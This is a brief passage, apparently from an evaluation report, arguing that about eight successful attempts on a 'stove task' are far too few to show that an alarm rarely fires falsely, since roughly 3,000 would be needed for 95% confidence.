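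Small trials can't establish that false alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one successful attempt in 1,000 sets off the alarm, a tester would need about 3,000 independent successful attempts with no false alarms. The stove task had roughly eight successful attempts and 11 failures.
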